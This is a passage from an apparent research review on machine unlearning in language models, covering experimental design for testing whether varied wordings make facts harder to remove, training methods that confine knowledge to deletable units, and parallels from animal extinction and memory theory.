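Unlearning should also be tested on wordings that were not used for it, because it may not carry over to them. Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims and applied gradient difference, an unlearning method, to one set. On claims from computer science, OLMo-3-7B's exact-match score fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the others. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) reports that forgetting became stronger on four datasets as the number of paraphrases in the unlearning request rose from one to eight. Each forget set should contain the same amount of text, so a set with only one wording should repeat it.

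The experimenter would apply several unlearning algorithms, such as gradient difference, SimNPO and RMU, because results from a single method could be misleading. In Krishnan and colleagues' work, for example, refusal training made frequency seem irrelevant. Every run would stop at the same degree of forgetting. The main outcome would be the share of facts that come back in a relearning test like Deeb and Roger's, compared with a retain-only model.

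### What each view predicts

The three views predict different shares of facts that retraining recovers. In their simplest forms, their predictions don't depend on how often a fact is repeated, so each row of the table applies to both 16 and 64 exposures. "Low", "middle" and "high" compare results within one view.

| Wordings learned | Forget set | Variety makes removal harder | Variety makes removal easier | The request decides |
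|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That wording | Low | Middle | Low |
| 1 | Unseen wording | Low | High | High |
| 4 | One learned wording | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| 4 | Unseen wording | Middle | Middle | High |
| 4 | All learned wordings | Middle | Middle | Low |
| 16 | One learned wording | High | Low | High |
| 16 | Unseen wording | High | Low | High |
| 16 | All learned wordings | High | Low | Low |

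If variety helps, the entry for one wording and an exact request is "middle", because the exact wording should partly make up for narrow storage.

The most informative test would use facts with 16 wordings and a forget set that contains all 16. High recovery would mean that variety protects a fact even then. Only the view that variety makes removal harder predicts this result. Low recovery would count against that view, and the results for an unseen wording would then distinguish between the other two.

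If repetition alone protects a fact, recovery should be higher after 64 exposures than after 16 in every row, and the number of wordings should make no difference. Krishnan and colleagues' result would then be an effect of frequency, as they interpreted it.

Protection may instead depend on how often the network saw each wording. With total exposures fixed, adding wordings reduces the exposures to each one, so no experiment can vary the two separately. If exposures per wording determine protection, recovery would fall as the number of wordings rose within a single column of the exposure table, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that variety makes facts easier to remove. Comparing across columns helps, because a fact with one wording and 16 exposures has the same number of exposures per wording as a fact with four wordings and 64 exposures. Recovery should then be about equal in those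 two conditions.

### How many facts it would take

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference between 50% recovery in one condition and 40% in another. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real (the power of the test), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The usual formula for the number of facts in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

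where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives

n = 7.84 · (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384

Six conditions would need about 2,300 facts. By the same formula, a comparison with 100 facts on each side could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Wu and colleagues tried to remove 100 facts from their set about invented people. With the 40 facts about two TOFU authors, the difference would have to be around 30 points.

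These figures assume that each fact is independent of the others. Facts about the same person tend to survive or fail together, so a second fact about someone adds less information than a fact about someone new. If there are k facts per person and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the experimenter should multiply n by

1 + (k − 1) · r

TOFU has 20 questions per author. Even a correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same author would multiply the number of facts required per condition by 2.9, to about 1,114. The design therefore uses one fact per person.

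The experimenter must test all 384 facts in each condition, but a relearning test uses most of the facts for retraining. If 80% go into retraining, a condition would need 1,920 facts to leave 384 for testing. To avoid needing more facts, the experimenter can divide the 384 into five parts and repeat the retraining five times, starting from the same unlearned network and leaving out a different part each time, so that every fact is tested once.

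To test whether 1 wording differs from 16 overall, the experimenter can combine the results from 16 and 64 exposures, which halves the number of facts needed in each condition to 192. Detecting a 10-point difference in the effect of variety between those two exposure levels takes about 768 facts per condition. With so many possible comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so the experimenter should choose the main one in advance.

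The amount of computing is manageable for small models. With three algorithms and three separately trained networks, the 16 combinations of condition and forget set would require 144 unlearning runs. Retraining five times after each run would make 720 retrainings.

### How the design could mislead

Unlearning the facts in one condition could disturb those in another. When Wei and colleagues removed half of the passages their model had seen 256 times, its knowledge of the other half also got worse. If an experimenter removed facts from all six conditions together, the damage from removing the easy ones could make the hard-to-remove ones look forgotten. A single run also couldn't stop at the same degree of forgetting for every condition. Each run should therefore start from a saved copy of the trained network and remove facts from only one condition, and the experimenter should use the remaining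 facts to measure the damage.

Conditions can also affect one another during training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's work, varied biographies of some people helped the network retrieve facts about others. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* reports a similar effect. When a fifth of the facts in training also appeared as requests, accuracy for lists rose from 0% to 74% on other facts that had appeared only as statements. If a network learns all six conditions together, learning facts in 16 wordings could change how it stores facts it sees in only one, which would hide some of the effect of variety. Wei and colleagues checked for interference by training extra models on one kind of inserted text at a time. Here, that would mean training some networks on a single condition each.

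In the condition with one wording and 64 exposures, the network may overfit, learning the exact text at the expense of the knowledge in it. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained a seven-billion-weight model on the same documents in small batches, its ability to draw inferences from them improved for about 20 exposures and then fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40. Poor recovery after 64 exposures to one wording could therefore reflect overfitting rather than successful unlearning. Larger batches with more unrelated text should reduce the problem, since training with and without paraphrases gave nearly the same result at a batch size of 256.

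Matching the starting scores is difficult because facts with more wordings will usually start with higher scores on unseen wordings, as they did for Wu and colleagues. Comparing only facts that start at the same level would undo the random assignment, since a one-wording fact with a high score is probably unusually easy, while a 16-wording fact with the same score may be ordinary. The main analysis should include every fact in its assigned group and correct for the starting level, with the matched comparison as a check. If the two disagree, the starting scores may be responsible for the apparent effect of variety.

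The number of wordings also measures variety imperfectly. Sixteen paraphrases from the same language model may differ by only a few words, and the network may treat them as nearly the same text. The experimenter could measure how similar the network's activations are for different wordings of a fact, and include a condition with more distinct formats, such as letters, lists and dialogues. The test wordings need variety too, because a condition would seem harder to unlearn if its training texts resembled the test wordings more than another condition's did. In the paraphrase tests by Skow and colleagues, questions with a changed modal verb beat competing types 68% of the time after unlearning, against 42% for questions with a changed word order.

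Finally, testing 384 facts in one network provides evidence about only that network. Another network trained on the same data in a different order might give a different result, and testing more facts in the first network would not reveal this. The three networks in the design are a bare minimum, and the analysis should treat differences between them as a separate source of error.

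## What happens when training keeps knowledge in one place?

Several groups have changed training so that chosen knowledge collects in a known part of the network, and then deleted that part. They did this because ordinary training leaves no separate record of a fact to delete. If knowledge is hard to remove because it is scattered, this method should make removal easy.

### Confining updates to one part

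The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Gradient routing lets the experimenter decide which weights a text may change. In its simplest form, the training step becomes

θ ← θ − η · m(x) · ∇ℓ(θ)

where m(x) is a mask with a 1 for every weight that text x may update and a 0 for every other weight. The network still uses all its weights to predict the text.

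For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues used a three-step recipe:

1. Add extra units to some layers of an untrained network.
2. Train it on everything, but on text labelled for removal, weaken or even reverse the updates to the original units in those layers, so that the extra units do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra units, then train briefly on text to be kept to repair the damage.

Deleting the units that hold certain knowledge can also damage the rest of the model, which then needs repair. In one test on a model with 700 million weights, researchers routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of units. Deleting those units raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69, but raised the loss on general educational text even more, by 1.94. After 32 training steps on general text, followed by retraining on two virology examples, the loss was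 still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. A rise of 0.18 means that the probability of each correct token was about 17% lower on average, so the lasting effect was selective but small.

### Why deleting a part can damage the rest

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) explain in *Memorization Sinks* why deletion can do so much harm. They trained networks on children's stories, some repeated many times, and let the repeated stories update only certain units. These networks learned general language more slowly than ordinary ones. Deleting those units also made the networks worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. The units had been active on every text, so the rest of the network had come to depend on their output.

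Their alternative, the memorization sink, keeps most units shared across all texts and uses the rest as a pool of sinks, without masking any gradients. Each story's identification number switches on a fixed selection of sinks. When the network trains on a repeated story, the shared units and that story's sinks both learn from it. Training on other stories then tends to overwrite what the shared units learned, but it changes that story's sinks much less because they are usually off. Memorized text therefore builds up in the sinks, and the shared units learn to work without any particular sink.

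In a test with 100 stories repeated 128 times each, an ordinary network's loss on those stories fell almost to zero. When a network was trained with sinks that were then removed, its loss on the stories was about 66% that of a network that had not memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models.

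Much of the memorization therefore remained, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore what had been removed. The method also needs every copy of a story to carry the same number. It tolerated errors in up to 10% of the numbers but isolated the stories much less well when half were wrong.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) went back to masking gradients but changed how the network treats text to be kept. Its method, selective gradient masking, divides the training texts into three groups. Texts labelled for removal update only the removable part of the network. Texts known to be safe pass through the network with that part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it. All other texts train the whole network in the usual way.

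Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the removable part consisted of 64 of the 4,096 units in the main block and one of the 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens).

Data filtering, the natural comparison, leaves the unwanted texts out of training. With perfect labels, it produces the retain-only model that other methods try to match. The best-known study of filtering for hazardous biology is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. But labels are rarely perfect. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous texts only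 by flagging many others. Only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous, and using it discarded over 8% of the training data.

Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters, one that left out biology articles and a stricter one that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. In the table, a score of 95% means the network predicted the text as well as an ordinary network would with 95% of the training compute. The last column shows how many retraining steps it took to bring biology back to an ordinary network's level.

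| Method | General knowledge | Related sciences | Biology | Steps to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 95% | 62% | 1% | 350 |
| Biology left out | 110% | 93% | 5% | 325 |
| Biology and related sciences left out | 115% | 33% | 4% | 350 |

The filtered networks scored above 100% on general knowledge because the training time saved by filtering was used for other articles. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it also reduced general knowledge by about 5% and knowledge of related sciences by considerably more.

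The most impressive result for gradient masking is its resistance to retraining. The network needed 350 steps to recover its biology knowledge, compared with only 50 for RMU, the method that scrambles activations. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as many as the original training set contained, so the network was mostly learning the subject again from scratch. Part of this resistance may have come from the network being slightly weaker overall, since its recovery later in retraining looked like that of an equally weak network trained without biology articles.

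However, even before Shilov and colleagues deleted the removable part, the network was only about as good at biology as an ordinary network trained with 15% of the compute. Strict masking had kept the network from learning most of the subject, so this experiment is closer to data filtering than to removing something the network had learned well. Looser masking let the network learn much more biology, and deletion still removed that knowledge well.

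### Varying how far the knowledge spreads

Roland and colleagues offer a better test, because their method lets experimenters adjust how strictly it confines knowledge. They developed the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), at AE Studio with Anthropic. It adds a small module to each layer for every subject a developer might want to remove. When the network trains on virology text, the virology modules are on and always learn, while the shared weights learn from that text with a probability the experimenter chooses. On general text, the modules are usually off, but a random one is occasionally turned on so that the network works with modules on or off.

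The smallest experiment used four topics in children's stories, such as alien encounters. The scores below again compare each network with an ordinary one at different points in its training, but they are now fractions, where 1 means equal to the fully trained ordinary network. Retraining used 128 passages on each topic. MaxEnt is an ordinary unlearning method that makes the network's predictions as uncertain as possible on texts it should forget.

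| Training | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, shared weights never learn the topic | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, they learn 30% of the time | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, they always learn | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Topic left out of training | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt after ordinary training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

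The filtered network, which never saw the topic, still scores 0.78 on it because all the stories use similar language. When the shared weights learned 30% of the time, deleting the module lowered the network's score to that level, and retraining improved it about as much as it improved the filtered network. The network still scored 0.89 after deletion when the shared weights always learned, and retraining restored almost all of the lost performance.

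The kept topic also started higher in that case, so part of the difference comes from the network having learned more. Residual access corrects for this by using the filtered network as the baseline. It is (0.89 − 0.78)/(1.04 − 0.78), or about 0.42, when the shared weights always learn, and slightly below zero when they learn 30% of the time. Both cases used the same texts, so this comparison is the most direct evidence that knowledge is harder to remove when it has spread through the network.

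The 30% setting also answers the objection to the Wikipedia experiment, because the network learned the topics almost as well as an ordinary network and still lost them when the modules were removed.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects they kept and on those they removed. When they retrained the model on 512 passages from each removed subject, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

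The modules make the layers' main blocks up to 10% larger during use, but training with GRAM took no more computing than training one ordinary model. Filtering took five times as much because it needs a separate model for each combination of subjects.

The results held for networks with 50 million to 5 billion weights, with only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. The networks in this comparison kept virology and had the other three subjects removed. The larger they were, the further they fell behind an ordinary network of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues note that larger networks were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. They haven't tested the effect of later training such a network to follow instructions, which could weaken the separation. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says it is "not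 sure it ever will be".

### Texts that nobody labelled

A developer who wants to remove virology will not find every text that mentions it. With data filtering, the network learns from each missed text as usual. Gradient routing is less affected by missed texts because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the removable part of the network has learned some virology from labelled texts, it also helps to predict unlabelled virology texts. This reduces the error on those texts, so the other weights have less to learn from them.

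Absorption works only if the removable part is active on the unlabelled texts. Cloud and colleagues also tried a design in which labelled texts used one set of units and all other texts used another. When some of the target stories were unlabelled, deleting the first set didn't make the network forget those stories, because the second set had learned about them separately.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then tried to remove the Spanish. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary network trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the largest tested was still very small.

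Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in an experiment on a model with 400 million weights. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for filtering, but its general ability was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

Confining storage during training seems to make incomplete labels matter much less, which bears on the coverage problem in ordinary unlearning. But in the experiments with missing labels, the unlabelled texts were mostly a random sample of the same kind of text as the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss virology in unusual places, such as a novel or a forum post, and Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question. The Wikipedia test is more realistic because articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology under other labels. In that test, masking removed more biology knowledge than the filter that left out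 only biology articles.

### Many contexts in one place

These experiments changed where the network stored knowledge. None of them compared a fact taught in one context with a fact taught in many. Still, the number of contexts alone doesn't determine how hard knowledge is to remove. Wikipedia describes biology in thousands of articles and many different wordings, yet deleting one small part of the network removed nearly all it had learned about biology. TOFU's facts mostly have one question and answer each, and ordinary unlearning methods still struggle to remove them.

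These results don't show whether learning something in varied contexts spreads that knowledge through an ordinary network, because the methods override where the network would otherwise have stored it. Most of the methods also remove whole subjects, which is easier than separating one fact from related facts.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, come closest to that task. They gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own selection of 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000 in each layer and trained a model with a billion weights. To unlearn an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar article. They measured knowledge with the inverse of TOFU's truth ratio, so a value above 1 meant that the model still knew the fact.

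The ratio fell sharply towards zero for most facts that appeared in only one article. Most of the exceptions were facts that a model trained without the article could also work out. But the ratio hardly changed for facts that appeared in several articles. Gradient ascent and NPO weakened both kinds of fact at similar rates. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, a model with the books' sinks switched off relearned the text about as slowly as a model that had never seen it. However, ten steps of retraining were enough to undo NPO.

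A model trained without the article would also have learned the shared facts from the other articles, so the method correctly left them in place. Their survival is therefore not proof that varied storage protects knowledge. Facts in several articles have usually appeared more often too, so the effects of variety and repetition are again hard to separate.

The experiment does show that the labels used in training determine what is easy to remove later. Shilov and colleagues labelled text by subject, so everything about biology went to the same part of the network, however many articles it came from. When text is labelled by article instead, a fact found in many articles collects in the shared units, and switching off any one article's sinks doesn't remove it. Ghosal and colleagues say that requests that don't match the original labels remain an open problem, and a request to remove one widely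 reported fact would be an example.

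## How well does memory theory fit neural networks?

The view that learning a fact in varied contexts makes it harder to remove is based on the theory of encoding variability, which explains why recall succeeds. Unlearning rewrites the weights that hold a memory, and the theory doesn't directly cover that kind of change. Research on extinction, brain damage and early neural networks comes closer to covering it.

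### Adding removal to the theory

In the earlier example of William Estes's model of learning, one study session connected 20 of a situation's 100 elements to the memory, and two sessions with fresh random samples connected 36 on average. Estes also applied the model to extinction, supposing that the elements present while a response fades lose their connection to it. We can therefore model a removal session as disconnecting the 20 elements that register during it.

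If the removal session exactly repeats a study session, the memory from one session loses all 20 of its connections, while the memory from two sessions keeps 16 of its 36. If the removal session uses a fresh random sample instead, both memories lose about a fifth of their connections, dropping from 20 to 16 and from 36 to about 29.

In this model, variety therefore adds connections but does not increase resistance to removal in a new context. The varied memory is easier to recall after removal only because it started out stronger, and residual access corrects for that difference. Concluding that variety makes removal harder requires the further assumption that removal reaches the contexts in the request but mostly misses the others.

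### Why an extinguished response comes back

A rat that hears a tone before each of several mild shocks learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades. This is called extinction, and it resembles most unlearning methods, which also use further training to weaken something already learned. In 1983, Mark Bouton and a colleague reported that the response returns when the rat hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened. This effect, which they called renewal, means that extinction suppressed the response without erasing what the rat had learned.

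Researchers label renewal experiments by the places used for learning, extinction and testing. In an ABA design, the animal learns in one place, undergoes extinction in another, and is tested back in the first. In ABC, it is tested in a third place. In AAB, it learns and undergoes extinction in the same place and is tested in a different one. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports tests of all three designs in rats that had learned to expect alcohol or sucrose. The response came back reliably in ABA, in only some rats in ABC, and not at all in AAB, so leaving the place of extinction was much less effective at restoring the response than returning to the place of learning.

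Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their language experiments. They taught one Gemma network only in English and another in both English and German, then applied unlearning in English to both. Asking questions in German was like an AAB test for the first network, but for the second it was a return to a learning context. The second network kept more of its German answers, though the difference was smaller than in the rats.

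Extinguishing a learned response in several places makes it less likely to return. Gunther, Denniston and Miller (1998), in *Conducting exposure treatment in multiple contexts can prevent relapse*, taught rats to fear a signal in one place, then extinguished the fear in one or three other places. The rats that had extinction in three places showed less fear in a neutral place. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* reproduces the effect in a simulated network with the total amount of extinction held constant. Fear in a new context started lower after extinction in four contexts than in one. Similarly, in unlearning, a forget set with more wordings or languages tends to leave less knowledge in the contexts it omits.

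*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) presents several human forgetting techniques as support for its own unlearning method. In one, people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling something when they see a cue for it. In another, experimenters tell people to forget a list they have just studied. Both techniques make memories less accessible, so they are better parallels for suppression than for removal. A third technique is the only one of the three that targets the stored memory itself. It reactivates a memory just before extinction training, in the hope of changing the memory while it is unstable.

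### Learning the response in several places

Researchers have also varied the number of places where rats first learned the response, which is much closer to storage diversity. In a second experiment, Gunther and colleagues conditioned rats in one or three places and extinguished the fear in three others. The rats conditioned in three places responded more in a neutral place than those conditioned in one. In *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization*, Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton (2012) found that learning in several contexts strengthened ABC renewal of a behavior that rats performed for a reward. The amount of training also affected renewal, so both repetition and variety seem to matter in rats.

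Chao and McConnell (2024), in *Increased Generalization, Stronger Acquisition, or Reduced Extinction?*, separated the two in people. Their 171 participants handled objects in small rooms decorated as a kitchen, dining room, study or shower room. During the learning phase, a remote-controlled fake cockroach crawled around inside a metal cookie tin when they opened it, but never appeared in a plastic ramen bowl. Half of the participants saw the cockroach six times in one room, and the other half saw it twice in each of three rooms. Everyone visited all three rooms, so the groups differed only in how many rooms the cockroach appeared in.

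Most participants then opened the tin six times in a room that looked like a doctor's office, and no cockroach appeared. After a break, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they expected the cockroach.

| Test | Learned in one room | Learned in three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| New room, after extinction | 5.00 | 6.93 |
| Doctor's office, after extinction | 1.76 | 2.83 |
| Original room, no extinction | 7.97 | 8.31 |

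Only the difference in the new room was statistically significant. Extinction was equally fast in both groups, and expectations had fallen to about 0.2 before the last round of extinction. Variety made the expectation no harder to suppress but more likely to return. Chao and McConnell attribute this to generalization, since a new room is likely to have more in common with three earlier rooms than with one.

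The experiment changed variety while holding repetition fixed, which is the comparison that unlearning research still lacks, and the result favors the first view. However, the experiment measured the return of an expectation that extinction had not erased in either group. It doesn't show that a memory learned in several places would better survive an operation that changed the memory itself. The participants may also have learned a simple rule, that the tin holds a cockroach everywhere except in the doctor's office. Chao and McConnell think this unlikely because such a rule would not explain the results of the groups that had no extinction.

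### A learning rule that predicts renewal

A standard model of conditioning, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, explains much of this with a few numbers. The signal and the room each have a weight, and the animal's expectation is the sum of the two. After every trial, both weights change by

η · (λ − expectation)

where λ is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and η is a small step size. If all weights start at zero and learning happens in one room, the signal and the room both end at 0.5. If learning alternates among three rooms, the signal takes part in every trial and reaches 0.75, while each room reaches only 0.25.

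Extinction in a new room lowers the weights of the signal and the room by equal amounts until they add up to zero. After learning in one room, the signal ends at 0.25 and the extinction room at −0.25. After learning in three rooms, they end at 0.375 and −0.375. The negative weight means that the extinction room now predicts safety. This weight applies only in that room, so in another new room the expectation returns to 0.25 after learning in one room, or 0.375 after learning in three. If extinction had alternated among three rooms, half as much of the expectation would have returned.

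These figures are the same as those from the linear memory because the two models are equivalent when the similarity between contexts is 0.5. The signal corresponds to the shared direction, and the rooms to the directions specific to each context.

The cockroach experiment partly tests the rule. Among participants who had no extinction, those who had learned in one room gave it an average rating of 4.31 without the tin, compared with 2.14 for those who had learned in three. The rule predicts this halving, though Chao and McConnell advise caution about the result. The rule also correctly predicts more renewal in a new room after learning in three rooms. But on return to a learning room, it predicts a weaker expectation after learning in three rooms (0.625) than after learning in one (0.75). The participants showed the opposite, so the rule is too simple to fully describe their memories.

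*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* uses related models to explain why giving extra shocks without the signal during extinction reduces renewal. In these models, the shocks stop the room from becoming a sign of safety, so more of the change has to occur in the link between the signal and the shock. An unlearning method could try something similar by preventing the forget set's particular wording from absorbing the change. But the extra shocks also made the rats slower to learn to fear a different signal, so they affected more than the original link.

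### Matching cues to memories

In 1973, Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed the encoding specificity principle, which holds that recall depends on the overlap between the cues present at learning and those present at retrieval. In their experiments, people studied words beside weakly related cues, such as "black" beside "train". Later they often failed to recognize a studied word they had just written down, yet could recall it when shown the original cue. A memory that seems lost in one test can therefore still be retrieved in another.

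Networks behave in much the same way after unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues' networks still continued biographies correctly after they had stopped answering questions about the same people. A network that had unlearned a fact through Hindi questions written in Latin letters still gave the fact when asked in Devanagari, the usual script. Encoding specificity is therefore a good guide to testing, and it implies that tests should include cues that resemble the original training texts.

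Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, try to locate the principle inside language models. Transformers, the type of network behind most such models, have attention layers that carry information between tokens. From each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, and combines them as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The better a token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value it receives. Dinh and colleagues propose that queries act as retrieval cues, keys as an index to memories, and values as their content.

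To test this, Dinh and colleagues gave seven models pairs of prompts with the same structure but different answers, and swapped parts of the calculation between the two prompts. Swapping only the values made the models give the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, and swapping both keys and values made them do so every time. When only the keys were swapped, the models still gave the right answer about 30% to 40% of the time, and they didn't switch to the other prompt's answer. The researchers compare this to human forgetting when a memory is intact but the person can't retrieve it.

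They then used passages from well-known books that the models could recite word for word. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, their method picked out keywords such as "dormouse", "caterpillar" and "mushroom". Setting the keys of these words to zero in a few attention heads disrupted recitation more than doing the same to random words, except in the two Llama 2 models. When they changed every attention head in OLMo 2, recitation dropped sharply for keywords but hardly at all for random words.

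These experiments support the idea that certain words in a prompt act as cues. They are weaker evidence about long-term memory, because the keys and values in attention come from the prompt. When Dinh and colleagues swapped them, they changed what the model was reading about but not the weights that store its knowledge. They also suggest that blocking keywords could serve as a form of unlearning, but this too would leave the weights unchanged. It would stop certain cues from working, and the knowledge would come back as soon as someone removed the block.

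### Separate traces or one general memory

Psychologists disagree about whether repeated experiences leave separate memories or merge into one. In the 1980s, Douglas Hintzman built a model called MINERVA 2 in which every experience leaves its own trace. A cue activates each trace in proportion to the cube of their similarity, and the model's response is the sum of the activated traces. General knowledge appears only at retrieval, when a cue activates many similar traces together. In rival theories, varied experiences gradually merge into a general memory that keeps what they have in common and loses their details.

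Both accounts can explain why someone who has met a fact in several wordings recognizes it in a new one. They differ on what happens when something removes part of the memory. Suppose MINERVA 2 has traces of one fact in three wordings, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the others. A cue in the second wording gives a response of

1 + 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 1.25

Deleting the trace of the first wording lowers this to 1.125, so the second wording keeps 90% of its strength. It would keep 50% in the linear memory, where contexts share weights, and nothing if the three wordings had merged completely.

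If a fact is stored as separate traces, variety makes removal harder because each new trace must also be deleted. If the traces merge into a general memory, a single removal request can weaken the fact in every context, including ones the request leaves out. If varied examples also make that memory less dependent on any one wording, a request in new words should affect it more easily, and variety should make removal easier.

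The three-language Qwen network of Xiang and colleagues behaved more like MINERVA 2. After unlearning in one language, it kept an average of 93% of its score in each of the other two, and after unlearning in two languages, it kept 74% in the third. MINERVA 2 gives 90% and 80%. But the similarity of 0.5 was arbitrary, and unlearning in one language lowered scores much more in a related one, as with English and German. Lizzo and Heck also found a shared part whose removal caused forgetting in every language. A training step changes weights that other facts also use, instead of adding a new trace beside the old ones. Separate traces may therefore match some results without describing how the network stores knowledge.

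In animals, the nearest thing to deleting a memory is damage to the hippocampus, a brain region many memories depend on. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed in their 1997 multiple trace theory that the hippocampus stores another trace of an event each time a person recalls it. Partial damage should then spare old memories more often than new ones, because old memories have had time to collect more traces. Sutherland, Sparks and Lehmann, in *Hippocampus and Retrograde Amnesia in the Rat Model*, review studies of rats and conclude that damage tends to affect recent and old memories equally. That gives little support to the idea that traces build up with time, although very extensive damage would destroy all of a memory's traces, however many it had.

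Repeated learning does seem to protect memories from hippocampal damage. In *Making context memories independent of the hippocampus*, Lehmann, Sparks and colleagues (2009) found that rats normally lost their memory of a place after such damage, but kept it if they had learned it over repeated sessions. They conclude that extra learning gradually strengthens the memory in other parts of the brain. In *Spaced Learning Parameters for HPC-Independent Context Fear Memory*, McCallum (2025) also describes spreading fear conditioning over several sessions as a way to make the memory less vulnerable.

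This resembles the first view, because the memory survives by being stored elsewhere. However, the rats learned about a particular place, so the experiments varied the number and spacing of sessions more than the contexts. Ordinary language models also have no separate system that takes over a fact after enough repetition. The methods that confine knowledge to removable units deliberately create such a division.

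### Networks that forget too easily

The first researchers to use neural networks as models of memory had the opposite problem from today's unlearning researchers: their networks forgot far too much. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, then trained it on the corresponding sums with a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the new ones. After five more rounds it was 1%, and after 15 the network could not answer any of the old sums.

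People forget much more gradually than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, people learned pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learned new partners for the same nonsense words. They forgot the old pairs only slowly. The sudden loss in networks became known as catastrophic interference.

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) traced catastrophic forgetting to overlap between distributed representations. If old and new items use the same weights, learning the new items changes the network's answers to the old ones. French reduced the overlap by strengthening the most active units for each item and weakening the rest, and the networks forgot less. According to his later review, networks with such sparse representations generalize less well to new examples.

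Unlearning is hard even though networks forget easily. One reason is that it has to be selective, and overlap makes a change aimed at one fact affect others. Another is that large models have already been trained on other material when they learn a fact. French describes work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington in which networks first trained on random examples from a regular domain showed no catastrophic interference in later learning. Language models have had a great deal of such training.

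The network may also have forgotten less than it seems. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) repeated the arithmetic experiment and then retrained the network on the lost sums and a new set, the sums with three. Accuracy on the lost sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes through the data. The network learned the new sums about as quickly over the first five passes, so that rise alone isn't evidence of a surviving memory. Over 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the old sums than on the new ones. A simulated network in *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) also relearned an extinguished association faster than it had first learned it.

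French points out that some forgetting in networks is deeper than this, and the same may be true of animals. He describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8 seconds. When the delay changed back to 40 seconds, they learned it no faster than they had learned the 8-second delay. Rats that first learned both delays mixed together could later switch quickly between them. The order of training therefore affected how much of the earlier learning survived, even though the tasks were the same.

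### Why relearning some items restores others

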